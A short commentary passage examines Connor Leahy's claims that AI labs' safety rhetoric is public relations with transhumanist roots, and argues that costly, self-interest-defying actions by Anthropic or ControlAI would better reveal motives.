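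Leahy goes further and calls Anthropic's talk of safety public relations, according to a CEOInterviews summary of one of his interviews. He traces the leading laboratories to the Extropians, a transhumanist group of the late 1980s, and to an extreme libertarianism that he thinks drove people to build superintelligence. In July 2026 he told Robert Wright that many of the engineers had wanted to build it since childhood, also according to a CEOInterviews summary. That may be true of some of them, but it is not evidence that their present arguments are wrong. Leahy himself once shared some of their enthusiasm and tried to rebuild GPT-2 in his dormitory. Actions against their own interests would be better evidence of both sides' motives. For example, Anthropic could stop a training run that a rival was sure to continue, and ControlAI could publish a finding that made its donors less afraid of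 superintelligence.
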